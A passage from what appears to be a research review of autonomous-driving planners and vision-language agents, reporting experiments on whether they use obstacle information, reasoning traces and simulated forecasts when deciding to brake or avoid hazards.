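In the first test, they placed a stationary vehicle in the lane, 40 m ahead. The share of scenes with a frontal collision rose from about one in four to about four in five, among the 24 that ran to completion. The model had driven 18 of these scenes without a frontal collision, but 13 of those 18 ended in one when the vehicle was added. The car could have stopped comfortably, since stopping required decelerating at only 0.35 to 1.4 m/s² while the obstacle was 8 to 24 m ahead. For comparison, a car that stops from 5 m/s within 12 m decelerates at about 1 m/s².

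The inserted vehicle might have looked artificial, so a second test used a vehicle already in the recording. In 38 scenes, a car ahead either continued on its recorded path or stopped at a point along it. The model never hit the moving car but hit the stopped one in 42.1 per cent of scenes.

In 24 of these scenes, the model had to brake to avoid a collision. It slowed by about 2 m/s compared with the run in which the other car kept moving, but still hit the stopped car in 13 of the 24. Across all 38 scenes, the average minimum gap between the cars shrank by 23.7 m, but this is weaker evidence because even a careful driver gets closer to a stopped car than to one that drives away.

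### Removing one input at a time

To find out what the plan depends on instead, Cercola and colleagues removed or replaced one input at a time in 120 recorded clips. They measured how far the average of six sampled plans moved along the road and, separately, across it.

Removing the car's recent motion changed the distance along the road roughly ten times as much as blanking the cameras. Removing only the information about turning, or swapping in a different reasoning trace, had less effect than blanking the cameras. In another 120 clips that NVIDIA had labelled as unusual, with roadworks, crowds of pedestrians or odd behaviour by other vehicles, removing recent motion had about 12 times as much effect as blanking the cameras. Vision had considerably more influence relative to recent motion on position across the road than on distance along it.

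This test has the same weakness as the VAD test. A planner without a record of the car's speed can't calculate how far the car will travel, so removing that record would disrupt even a planner that always brakes for obstacles. The matched scenes are better evidence because they change only the obstacle.

Cercola and colleagues also examined 273 moments from ordinary recorded drives when a stationary object was 8 to 45 m ahead. The planned distance correlated with the car's speed (0.65) but not with the distance to the object (0.01). However, the driver did not need to brake for any of the objects, most of which were cars parked at the kerb, so a good planner would ignore their distance too. Only 2.5 per cent of plans in these scenes entered an object's footprint, so the failure seldom appears in everyday driving.

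Recordings rarely show a car driving at speed towards something standing in its lane, because human drivers seldom do this. nuScenes has only a handful of frames that meet the researchers' strict definition of this situation. A model could therefore fail in it almost every time and still get a good average score. This rarity might also help explain why the model learned to rely on the car's speed, although the experiments do not test how training caused the problem.

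### Reasoning that hardly changes the plan

A model can also describe a hazard correctly without the description affecting its planned path. Swapping the reasoning trace in the 120 clips moved the plan along the road less than any other change. In a separate test, Cercola and colleagues rotated a stopped vehicle 8 m ahead so that it stood across the lane instead of facing along it. The share of traces that called for a stop rose from 10.4 to 99.0 per cent, but the planned distance increased slightly, by 0.41 m.

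The second test is weaker evidence than it looks from its numbers. Most plans at 8 m already had the car braking nearly to a stop, so they could not get much shorter. A vehicle standing across the lane also takes up less of the lane's length, which leaves a little more space in front of it. Cercola and colleagues treat the result only as supporting evidence, because turning the vehicle changes the images as well as the trace.

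*More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) gives an example of a similar split between reasoning and plan in driving models that receive their recent motion as text. The car is waiting at a red light with pedestrians nearby. Adding a small sideways error to the recorded velocities made two models plan to swerve. One of them also writes out its reasoning, and it still correctly wrote that the car should stay where it was.

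### A stopping penalty during generation

The model might hit obstacles because its trajectory generator cannot produce a path that stops in time. To check this, Cercola and colleagues added an obstacle penalty while the generator was producing a path, without changing the network's weights.

The generator uses flow matching. It starts with random noise and turns it into a path through a series of small steps. The repair adds a term to each step:

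xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + Δt × u(xₖ) − ηₖ∇E(xₖ)

xₖ is the unfinished path at step k, u is the change the network proposes, and Δt is the step size. E is a penalty that grows as the path goes further past a safe stopping point. Its gradient, ∇E, points in the direction in which the penalty rises fastest, so subtracting it pulls the path back towards that point. ηₖ sets the strength of the pull. Smaller terms in E penalise excessive speed, reversing and jerky movement.

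The safe stopping point is

safe distance = distance to the obstacle's centre − half its length − length of the car's front − buffer

with a minimum of 1 m. Suppose that the obstacle's centre is 20 m away, half its length is 2 m, the car's front extends 4 m beyond its reference point, and the buffer is 2 m. The car should then travel no more than 12 m. For an obstacle 8 m away, the formula gives 0 m, so even the minimum distance of 1 m uses up half of the buffer.

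When it used each obstacle's exact position and size, the penalty cut the share of plans that entered the obstacle's footprint from 58.1 to 14.5 per cent at the first sites and from 65.0 to 6.0 per cent at the new sites. In the 24 AlpaSim scenes where the model had to brake for a stopped car, collisions fell from 13 to zero.

This is evidence of action-side sufficiency, because the same generator produced safe plans once it received the constraint. It does not quite prove that the network could have braked in time by itself, since the penalty changes the path directly and a strong enough penalty would shorten almost any plan. The unaided plans that braked nearly to a stop at 8 m are independent evidence that the network can plan hard braking.

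The penalty also made the car very cautious. It was always on in the AlpaSim runs, where the median gap to the stopped car was 18 m. In the ordinary recorded scenes, it made the planned distance follow the distance to objects that the driver had simply passed. These results show that the model can stop, but they don't show that it can choose when to stop.

A simpler repair would be to pick the best of several ordinary plans. Cercola and colleagues argue that this would often fail, because all six sampled plans entered the footprint in 21.5 per cent of real scenes. But they also report that 2.5 per cent of plans entered it in the ordinary recorded scenes. The two figures are hard to reconcile unless they come from different scenes or different camera inputs.

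### Taking the distance from the model's own state

A car on the road has no simulator to tell it exactly where an obstacle is. Cercola and colleagues therefore trained small readouts to estimate, from the model's visual representation, whether there was an obstacle and how far away it was. They used these estimates in the same penalty. The table shows the share of plans that entered the footprint:

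| Source of the obstacle's position | First sites | New sites |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 58.1% | 65.0% |
| Exact geometry | 14.5% | 6.0% |
| Readout of averaged image features | 13.4% | 28.6% |
| The same, with a telephoto camera added | 16.1% | 18.5% |
| Readout that keeps the features' positions | 16.3% | 11.7% |

The first readout did slightly better than exact geometry at the first sites, but it also shortened plans on clear roads by 4.63 m. At the new sites, its distance estimates were off by 3.28 m on average, and it tended to overestimate the distance to nearby obstacles. In the earlier example, an overestimate of 3 m would move the stopping point from 12 to 15 m and put the front of the car 1 m inside the obstacle. The last readout reduced the average error to 2.21 m and did not shorten plans on clear roads.

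The visual representation therefore contains enough information about distance to prevent most of these collisions. This is stronger evidence that the safety-relevant information is available than the 0.998 for detecting an obstacle, because a planner needs the distance to determine where to stop.

The readouts did not transfer from CARLA to the more realistic images in AlpaSim. Retraining them on those images improved detection and distance estimates, but they still had trouble telling a stopped car blocking the lane from a car moving ahead. In the stopped-car test, that difference determines whether the model has to brake. The availability of obstacle information is therefore well established for the CARLA obstacles but not for the stopped car in AlpaSim. Some of the collisions in that test may have happened because the model did not clearly represent that the car had stopped.

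### Brief checks on two other models

Cercola and colleagues ran the full set of tests only on Alpamayo-1.5, but ran shorter checks on two other models. One of these, Senna, chooses a driving decision in words, such as "decelerate" or "stop". It chose to decelerate or stop in 12 per cent of cases both with and without a hazard, although its output often mentioned the stopped vehicle. Changing its speed input did affect how often it braked.

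In a set of recorded scenes, VaVAM's plans entered obstacles' footprints much less often than Alpamayo-1.5's did. In simulation, however, VaVAM collided at the same rate as Alpamayo-1.5 and left the road in most runs. Swerving off the road can therefore look like successful avoidance when plans are scored by footprint intrusion. VaVAM plans from video without a separate record of the car's speed. When the researchers gave it the same image repeatedly, so that nothing seemed to move, its plans were too short to reach anything and its intrusion rate fell to zero.

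The three models differ in their training data, inputs and outputs, so the failures may not have the same cause. The main tests used only simulated hazards.

### A traffic light that does stop the car

Other safety-relevant variables can strongly affect a driving planner. In *Exploring the Causality of End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024), changing a traffic light from green to red made a simulated car slow down and brake before the stop line.

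The planner in that study, DriveInsight, combines camera and laser-scanner data into a map-like view of the surroundings. The simulator also gives it separate inputs for things such as traffic lights, obstacles and speed. The experimenters changed only the colour in the traffic-light input, so the edit was as narrow as the lava switch in the opening example. They describe the result but don't give the number of trials.

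They also set each input to zero and measured a driving score from 0 to 100:

| Input set to zero | Driving score |
|---|---|
| None | 95.3 |
| Traffic lights | 49.7 |
| Map-like view from cameras and laser scanner | 51.7 |
| Current speed | 88.6 |
| Obstacles | 94.9 |

The planner evidently used information about obstacles from two sources, the obstacle input and the map-like view, so removing the obstacle input made almost no difference. When the experimenters hid parts of the map-like view, the car hit obstacles more often. When they set the recorded speed to a constant 10 m/s, the car accelerated but still steered around obstacles.

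DriveInsight relied less on its speed input than VAD or Alpamayo-1.5 did. One possible reason is that the researchers hid inputs at random during training to stop the planner from depending on shortcuts. Another is that the training data came from a program that follows traffic rules, and the researchers discarded any drive with a violation, so a red light reliably meant braking. No experiment tested either explanation separately. The traffic-light result also starts from a correct label, so it doesn't show whether the planner could recognise a red light in an image and then act on it.

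### Removing or moving other road users inside the planner

A planner that represents each road user separately allows a direct test of one obstacle at a time. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CADET*, did this with SparseDrive, which keeps a vector for every object it detects. They replaced one vector with a neutral value and measured how far the plan moved:

influence of object i = ‖plan with all objects − plan without object i‖

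Objects were classified as relevant or irrelevant based on their position, speed and type. For example, a vehicle ahead in the car's path is relevant, while a distant roadside object is not. On average, removing a relevant object moved the plan 9.5 times as far as removing an irrelevant one.

This is good evidence that SparseDrive's plans depend on relevant objects. But in individual frames, the most influential irrelevant object moved the plan as far as a relevant one. Removing these irrelevant objects changed the standard measures of plan error by less than 0.1 m, so those measures would not reveal their influence. The test covers only objects that SparseDrive detects, and a large change in the plan does not necessarily make it safer.

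In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) changed where another vehicle seemed to be heading. They studied a policy that imitates human driving, a policy trained by reinforcement learning, and SMART, a model that predicts the paths of several vehicles. They trained one probe to read another vehicle's future position and a second to read the car's own planned position, from 1 to 4 seconds ahead.

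They then edited the other vehicle's vector in an early layer, either to put that vehicle on the car's planned path and see whether the plan would avoid it, or to correct a wrong prediction. The second probe read the plan from a later layer, and this plan changed as intended in 36 of 59 cases for the imitation policy, 37 of 58 for the reinforcement-learning policy and 40 of 64 for SMART.

These edits are closer to changing a hazard than the edits to the Sokoban agent's own future moves, because another vehicle's path is a fact about the world. But Jeon and colleagues measured the outcome with a probe and do not report whether the car drove differently. They show some examples in which random edits left the plan unchanged or made it worse, but they give no success rate for random edits. The probes also divide the surroundings into squares 12.5 m wide, which is too coarse to distinguish a near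 miss from a collision.

In the same study's imitation policy, information about a vehicle that the car was about to hit became clearly stronger than usual only in the last second before the collision. The reinforcement-learning policy showed a similar pattern but had few collisions to analyse. These policies may crash because information about the hazard becomes available too late, whereas Alpamayo-1.5 represented the obstacle in the CARLA scenes and still planned to hit it.

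### Planners that receive predicted futures

ForeDrive is closer to a model-based agent because its planner receives a world model's predictions as an input. Its predictor estimates latent states for 1, 2, 3 and 4 seconds ahead, and the planner uses them together with the current image. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *ForeDrive*, replaced these predictions in a trained planner and tested it on 12,147 recorded scenes. All the scores in the table run from 0 to 100:

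| Future supplied to the planner | Overall | Time to collision | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's predictions | 89.4 | 95.4 | 83.6 |
| Latent states of the real future images | 89.6 | 96.0 | 83.5 |
| Predictions in the wrong time order | 89.4 | 95.4 | 83.6 |
| Nothing (zeros) | 88.0 | 95.9 | 81.2 |
| The present, repeated | 87.0 | 93.7 | 81.7 |
| Predictions from another scene | 87.0 | 93.2 | 81.7 |

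Giving the planner another scene's future made its plans less safe, so it does use the predictions. But removing the predictions slightly raised the time-to-collision score and reduced progress, so on average they helped the car get further rather than keep a safer distance.

The shuffled-order result is concerning for hazards because a pedestrian who will be in the lane in one second requires a different response from one who will be there in four. The scores suggest that ForeDrive's planner makes almost no use of this timing, perhaps because the predictions are too blurred to show it. However, the edits replace whole futures, and none adds or removes just a pedestrian. The scores are also averaged over thousands of mostly uneventful scenes, in which the other vehicles follow their recorded paths whatever the car does.

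Kwon and colleagues tested a planner that searches through rollouts before it acts. It avoided obstacles only when it received their coordinates. To try to make it avoid obstacles without the coordinates, they trained the world model to detect whether an obstacle was present and changed the planner's score to penalise latent states like those in recordings with obstacles. On states computed from real images, empty roads then scored clearly better than roads with obstacles, but the planner still avoided no obstacles.

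Part of the reason may be that the rollouts lose information about the obstacle. The probe's AUROC fell most at the first imagined step, from 0.85 to 0.79. But the probe was trained only on states computed from real images, so it may just be less accurate on imagined ones. The score may also have been too crude. An obstacle can remain in view whether the car steers around it or into it, so penalising its presence may not help the planner choose between the two.

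Qu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, gave a search-based planner a direct estimate of collision risk. It receives an accurate overhead view of the road from CARLA, and its world model predicts the outcome of each candidate manoeuvre. A separate output, trained on recorded crashes, estimates the probability of a collision. They took three versions of the planner, all built on the same trained model, and drove each one over 76 routes three times:

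| Version | Pedestrians hit per 100 km | Vehicles hit per 100 km | Red lights run per 100 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy network alone | 19.5 | 27.9 | 1.3 |
| Search without collision risk | 20.6 | 31.7 | 5.7 |
| Search with collision risk | 12.7 | 28.3 | 4.3 |

As in Wang's robot experiment, adding a collision term to the score reduced collisions without changing the world model. The reduction was mainly in collisions with pedestrians, and the change for vehicles was within the variation between the three repeats. Search made the car run more red lights than the policy network alone did, and the collision term removed only some of that increase.

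Qu and colleagues also applied the planner to 200 recorded situations that had ended in a crash. Its plans had an average predicted collision risk of 0.013, compared with 0.166 for the recorded driver's actions. But the policy network's proposals already had a risk of 0.016, so most of the improvement in these situations came from the policy and not from comparing rollouts.

The researchers also trained DreamerV3 on the same recordings. It hit 1.1 pedestrians per 100 km, compared with 5.5 for the best version of their own planner, which had extra training on encounters with pedestrians. DreamerV3 uses rollouts only in training, so a planner can avoid pedestrians without simulating what they will do next while it drives.

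## Vision-language agents that can simulate before acting

A vision-language agent uses a model that takes in images and text and writes out the agent's next action. Some of these agents can first predict what an action would do, either by calling a separate simulator or by generating pictures of the result. Researchers can inspect these predictions directly and compare them with what the agent does next, whereas they had to use probes to decode the recurrent Sokoban networks' plans.

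### A simulator as an optional tool

*Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, January 2026) tested nine models from the GPT, Llama and Qwen families. On each turn, the agent writes up to three moves and chooses whether to make them in the real environment or in a simulator. Simulating the moves adds as many as three predicted images to the agent's record.

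The agents had four tasks: crossing a frozen lake without falling into a hole (FrozenLake), finding an object indoors, moving blocks with a robot arm, and Sokoban. The simulator was a copy of the real environment, so bad forecasts can't explain a failure to benefit from it. Each model did the tasks without the simulator, with the option to use it, and with instructions to use it before every real move.

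| Model | Episodes with a simulation, when optional | Success without simulator | Success, optional | Success, compulsory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 27% | 22% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 40% | 36% | 30% |
| GPT-5-mini | 61% | 41% | 43% | 16% |
| GPT-5 | 21% | 47% | 48% | 38% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 99.6% | 35% | 27% | 23% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 66% | 42% | 38% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7% | 20% | 20% | 8% |
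| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 53% | 40% | 34% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 22% | 37% | 33% | 24% |

Average success across the nine models fell from 37 per cent without the simulator to 33 per cent when it was optional and 22 per cent when it was compulsory. The agents also answered questions about pictures, with a video generator as the simulator, and their accuracy hardly changed. GPT-5 never called the generator, and only the two Llama models called it for more than a tenth of the questions.

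Part of the drop in performance when simulation is compulsory may come from the rules of the test. An episode lasts at most 15 turns, and in the published algorithm a simulation uses a turn, like a real move. GPT-4o-mini averaged 12.3 simulations in 14.4 turns, which left about two turns for acting. Its score of 4 per cent therefore shows that it used its turns badly, but is weak evidence of whether it understood the forecasts.

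GPT-5 did better with the simulator on FrozenLake, the task with the clearest hazard. It succeeded in 49 of 64 episodes without the simulator, 57 when it was optional and 58 when it was compulsory. The improvement with the optional simulator is hard to attribute to the forecasts. Sixteen episodes changed outcome, 12 for the better and 4 for the worse, but GPT-5 called the simulator in only 13 of the 64, so at least three of the changes happened without a forecast. The compulsory result is better evidence, since GPT-5 simulated in 94 per cent of those episodes. Qian and colleagues don't report falls into holes separately from other failures.

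Newer models can gain much more from simulation. *DynaDrive-Bench* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language-model agents, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, that plan a person's driving day in a simulated city. When the agents previewed candidate plans in a copy of the city that ran on forecasts, their average score rose from 34.6 to 48.2 out of 100. With previews, Opus 5.5 left 2 of 144 days unfinished instead of 10, but it reached only 77 per cent of appointments on time, down from 95 per cent.

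### Not asking, misreading and not acting

A forecast can fail to prevent harm because the agent never requests it, misunderstands it, or understands it but doesn't change its action. Suppose an agent in FrozenLake simulates a move to the right, and the resulting image shows the figure in a hole. If the agent then writes "the path is clear," it has misread the image. If it writes "I would fall in" and moves right anyway, it has understood the forecast but not acted on it.

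The call rates measure the first failure directly. For the second, Qian and colleagues report that agents misused about 15 per cent of predicted rollouts. They asked GPT-4o to compare each agent's transcripts with and without the simulator and name the main reason for any difference. GPT-4o agreed with human judges on 82 per cent of 60 cases. Misinterpretation and confusion were the main problems in the picture questions, while in the agent tasks the agents more often kept planning without making progress.

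They also write that agents often discounted the simulator and became more confident in a wrong first guess. This is the failure that matters most for authority, but they don't report how often it happened.

Hu and colleagues' eight driving agents complete a day only if the car comes home with enough fuel or charge for the next day's commute. The agents knew how much they needed, yet running short was the most common failure for six of them. A one-sentence reminder cut these failures by 40 to 68 per cent, so in many cases the agents could produce the safe plan but had given the reserve too little weight.

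An agent can also react to a forecast without becoming safer. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, gave four language models optional predictions of the safety consequences of their actions. In digital office tasks, the agents consulted the predictions in 25 to 47 per cent of cases. They changed their action in 88 to 95 per cent of the cases counted for that measure, but became safer in only 0 to 20 per cent. The three measures have different denominators, so they can't be multiplied. In household tasks, GPT-5.6 Terra never consulted the predictions.

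Zhao and colleagues also tried a gate that blocks any action predicted to cause a violation and makes the agent revise it. In the office tasks, the gate raised the safety score for all four models, by 3 to 10 points, whereas optional predictions changed it by −3 to +3 points. In the household tasks, the gate raised the rate of confirmed safe success for only one of the four. Like a latent safety filter, the gate can stop only the violations that the prediction catches. They also tested seven prediction models and found that a model could miss many risks despite high overall accuracy, because most recorded actions were harmless.

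Robot policies that generate future video along with their actions show the second failure inside a single network. *Beyond Visual Quality* (2026) tested whether such policies improve when they choose among several actions by scoring the imagined outcomes, using scores for image quality, physical consistency and task progress. This recovered little of the improvement that a perfect choice would have brought.

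*How Much Can Best-of-N Help a World Action Model?* (2026) identifies one reason a policy can fail to use its forecast. In two kitchen tasks, a linear probe of the imagined future could partly predict which actions would turn out well, with rank correlations of 0.31 to 0.54. The policy's own value estimate, which should have used this information to rank actions, lost it in its last layer.

### Agents that draw the futures they consider

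In the second design, one model both simulates and acts. *Train an Imaginative Agent* (October 2026) describes Agima, which proposes an action, generates an image of the result and uses that image to choose its next action. The researchers trained it on expert play, with the real image after each move as the target for its generated image. They also trained an otherwise similar agent to write only the actions.

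Both agents then faced harder versions of four tasks. In Pacman, they had to collect all the food while a ghost chased them; in Maze, find a path to a goal; in Sokoban, solve four-box puzzles after training on two boxes; and in PushT, push a T-shaped block into place. The experiment varied how many actions an agent had to carry out before it saw a real image again. Each cell shows success without imagined images, then with them.

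| Actions before real feedback | Pacman | Maze | Sokoban | PushT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25%, 38% | 54%, 59% | 10%, 53% | 12%, 24% |
| 5 | 1%, 37% | 23%, 40% | 2%, 40% | 1%, 18% |
| 10 | 0%, 7% | 2%, 21% | 0%, 15% | 1%, 9% |
| Whole episode | 0%, 6% | 0%, 3% | 0%, 19% | 3%, 3% |

Imagined images helped most over stretches of five actions, where the action-only agent almost never succeeded in three of the tasks. Over longer stretches, both agents did badly. With real feedback after every action, Agima succeeded in 84 per cent of Pacman games, so its imagined images were a poor substitute for real ones there. Imagination was not always necessary, since another model, Qwen3-VL-8B, solved 85 per cent of the mazes over stretches of three actions after training on actions alone.

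To check whether Agima uses its images, the researchers replaced them while it was planning five actions at a time:

| Image supplied after each planned action | Pacman | Maze | Sokoban | PushT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agima's own prediction | 37% | 40% | 40% | 18% |
| Blank grey image | 0% | 8% | 1% | 1% |
| Last real image | 0% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| True image of the result | 81% | 69% | 43% | 47% |

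This is strong evidence that the images affect Agima's plans. It does not isolate the effect of the ghost, because each replacement also changes where Pacman, the walls and the food appear. If the agent keeps receiving the last real image, it appears not to have moved, so its next move would probably be wrong even in a maze without ghosts. True images more than doubled success in Pacman, but they correct Pacman's position as well as the ghost's.

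### Ghost deaths and stuck boxes

*Train an Imaginative Agent* shows single examples of failures but doesn't report how many were deaths by ghost, unrecoverable pushes or other causes. In one Pacman game, the ghost catches the agent on the 17th action, while the imagined game continues for seven more. In one Sokoban failure, the agent stops with two of four boxes in place, which doesn't necessarily mean that a box was stuck.

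Some of the test sets focus on these hazards. In the Pacman traps, an agent that goes for the nearer food first can no longer finish the level, and it gets no real feedback along the way. On an 8 × 8 grid with four pieces of food, the action-only agent never succeeded, Agima succeeded 22 per cent of the time with one imagined plan, and a version trained to compare two plans succeeded 54 per cent of the time. In Sokoban levels with tempting pushes that make the puzzle unsolvable, the three agents succeeded 12, 22 and 60 per cent of the time with two boxes. With four boxes, the rates were 1, 27 and 24 per cent, so comparing two plans no longer helped.

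These results come closer to testing hazard avoidance, but an agent can still fail a trap level by stopping early or losing track of its position. The Pacman agent also had little practice in rejecting fatal plans, since only 3.6 per cent of its two-plan training examples included a death. Some of its gain may come from better general route planning.

### Why a visible forecast doesn't prove use

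An agent may make a move after its simulation shows that the move is safe, even though it would have made the same move if the simulation had shown a disaster. The driving model whose written reasoning hardly changed its path has the same problem.

Agima's training shows how this could happen. In one type of Sokoban example, the agent tries an alternative push, generates an image of the result, rejects the push and returns to the expert's plan. Every alternative in these examples leads to a dead end. A model could therefore learn to reject any push it labels as an alternative, without checking the image for a stuck box.

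Reinforcement learning produced behaviour that is harder to explain this way. The researchers rewarded the version that compares plans only when it solved the puzzle. Before this training, when it wrote a second plan, it had judged the first a failure in 32 to 58 per cent of cases, depending on the test set. After training, it had done so in 100 per cent of cases. When the researchers carried out those rejected first plans, 95.5 to 100 per cent failed.

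The agent's verdict therefore determines whether it plans again, and its negative verdicts are nearly always right. But the agent could base its verdict on the list of moves, the images or both. It also misses many failures. It solved 41 per cent of 400 puzzles and wrote a second plan in about 31 per cent, so in at least 28 per cent it carried out a first plan that failed and never wrote a second.

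A model can also use an image without benefiting from it. Yan, Yan and colleagues (*See2Think*, 2026) let four models mark up images while answering questions, and sometimes returned a plausible but wrong version of the marked-up image. In questions about three-dimensional scenes, the wrong images lowered accuracy by about 14 points on average, so the models did rely on the images. Yet over all 1,200 questions, three of the four models did better reasoning in text alone than with correctly marked-up images. *Sketch, Don't Paint* (2026) uses a related test that omits the generated image, and calls the image "decorative" if accuracy doesn't change significantly.

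### Swapping the forecast

The decisive test keeps the current image, the instructions and the proposed action the same, and changes only whether the forecast contains the hazard. The effect on the action is

effect = P(agent takes the action | safe forecast) − P(agent takes the action | forecast with hazard)

In FrozenLake, an experimenter could wait until the agent simulates a move to the right, then return an image of the figure either on safe ice or in a hole. Some possible results are:

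| Moves right after safe forecast | Moves right after forecast of a fall | Effect | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 0.8 | the forecast has authority over the move |
| 90% | 90% | 0 | the agent misreads the forecast or doesn't act on it |
| 10% | 10% | 0 | the agent avoids the move for another reason |

Asking the agent to describe the forecast would help distinguish the two explanations in the second row. The third row could describe a careful agent that had already noticed the hole in the current image, which is a problem with using FrozenLake. If the current image shows solid ice, an agent may be right to distrust a forecast of a fall. A better hazard is one the agent can't predict from the current image, such as which way a ghost will turn at a junction, because both forecasts are then believable. A third forecast with a harmless change of similar size, such as a moved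 piece of food, would show whether the agent reacts to danger or to any unexpected change.

A limited search found no study that has run this test on a vision-language agent. Agima's image replacements are a similar method, and its design would make the test fairly simple to run. An experimenter could move the ghost in one generated image, leave everything else unchanged, and let the agent continue planning.

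In *What Matters in Designing World Action Models*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) edited the future imagined by robot policies while leaving the current image unchanged. They did not add or remove a hazard. Mixing noise into the future changed the predicted actions by less than 1 per cent, although even the strongest setting kept part of the original content. Reversing the order of two future frames changed the actions by about 2 per cent in familiar settings and 13 to 14 per cent in unfamiliar ones, where success fell by 24 to 32 points. Shuffling the order had made no difference to ForeDrive's driving plans, so the importance of frame order varies between designs.

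In the closest experiment on safety, Zhao and colleagues altered the content of their agents' safety predictions in five ways and found that the safety gains could persist. A warning may make an agent more cautious regardless of its content, in which case fewer violations don't show that the agent used the prediction. They also supplied predictions verified by running the action in a sandbox. Violations still occurred later in the task, because a correct prediction for one action does not cover the actions after it.
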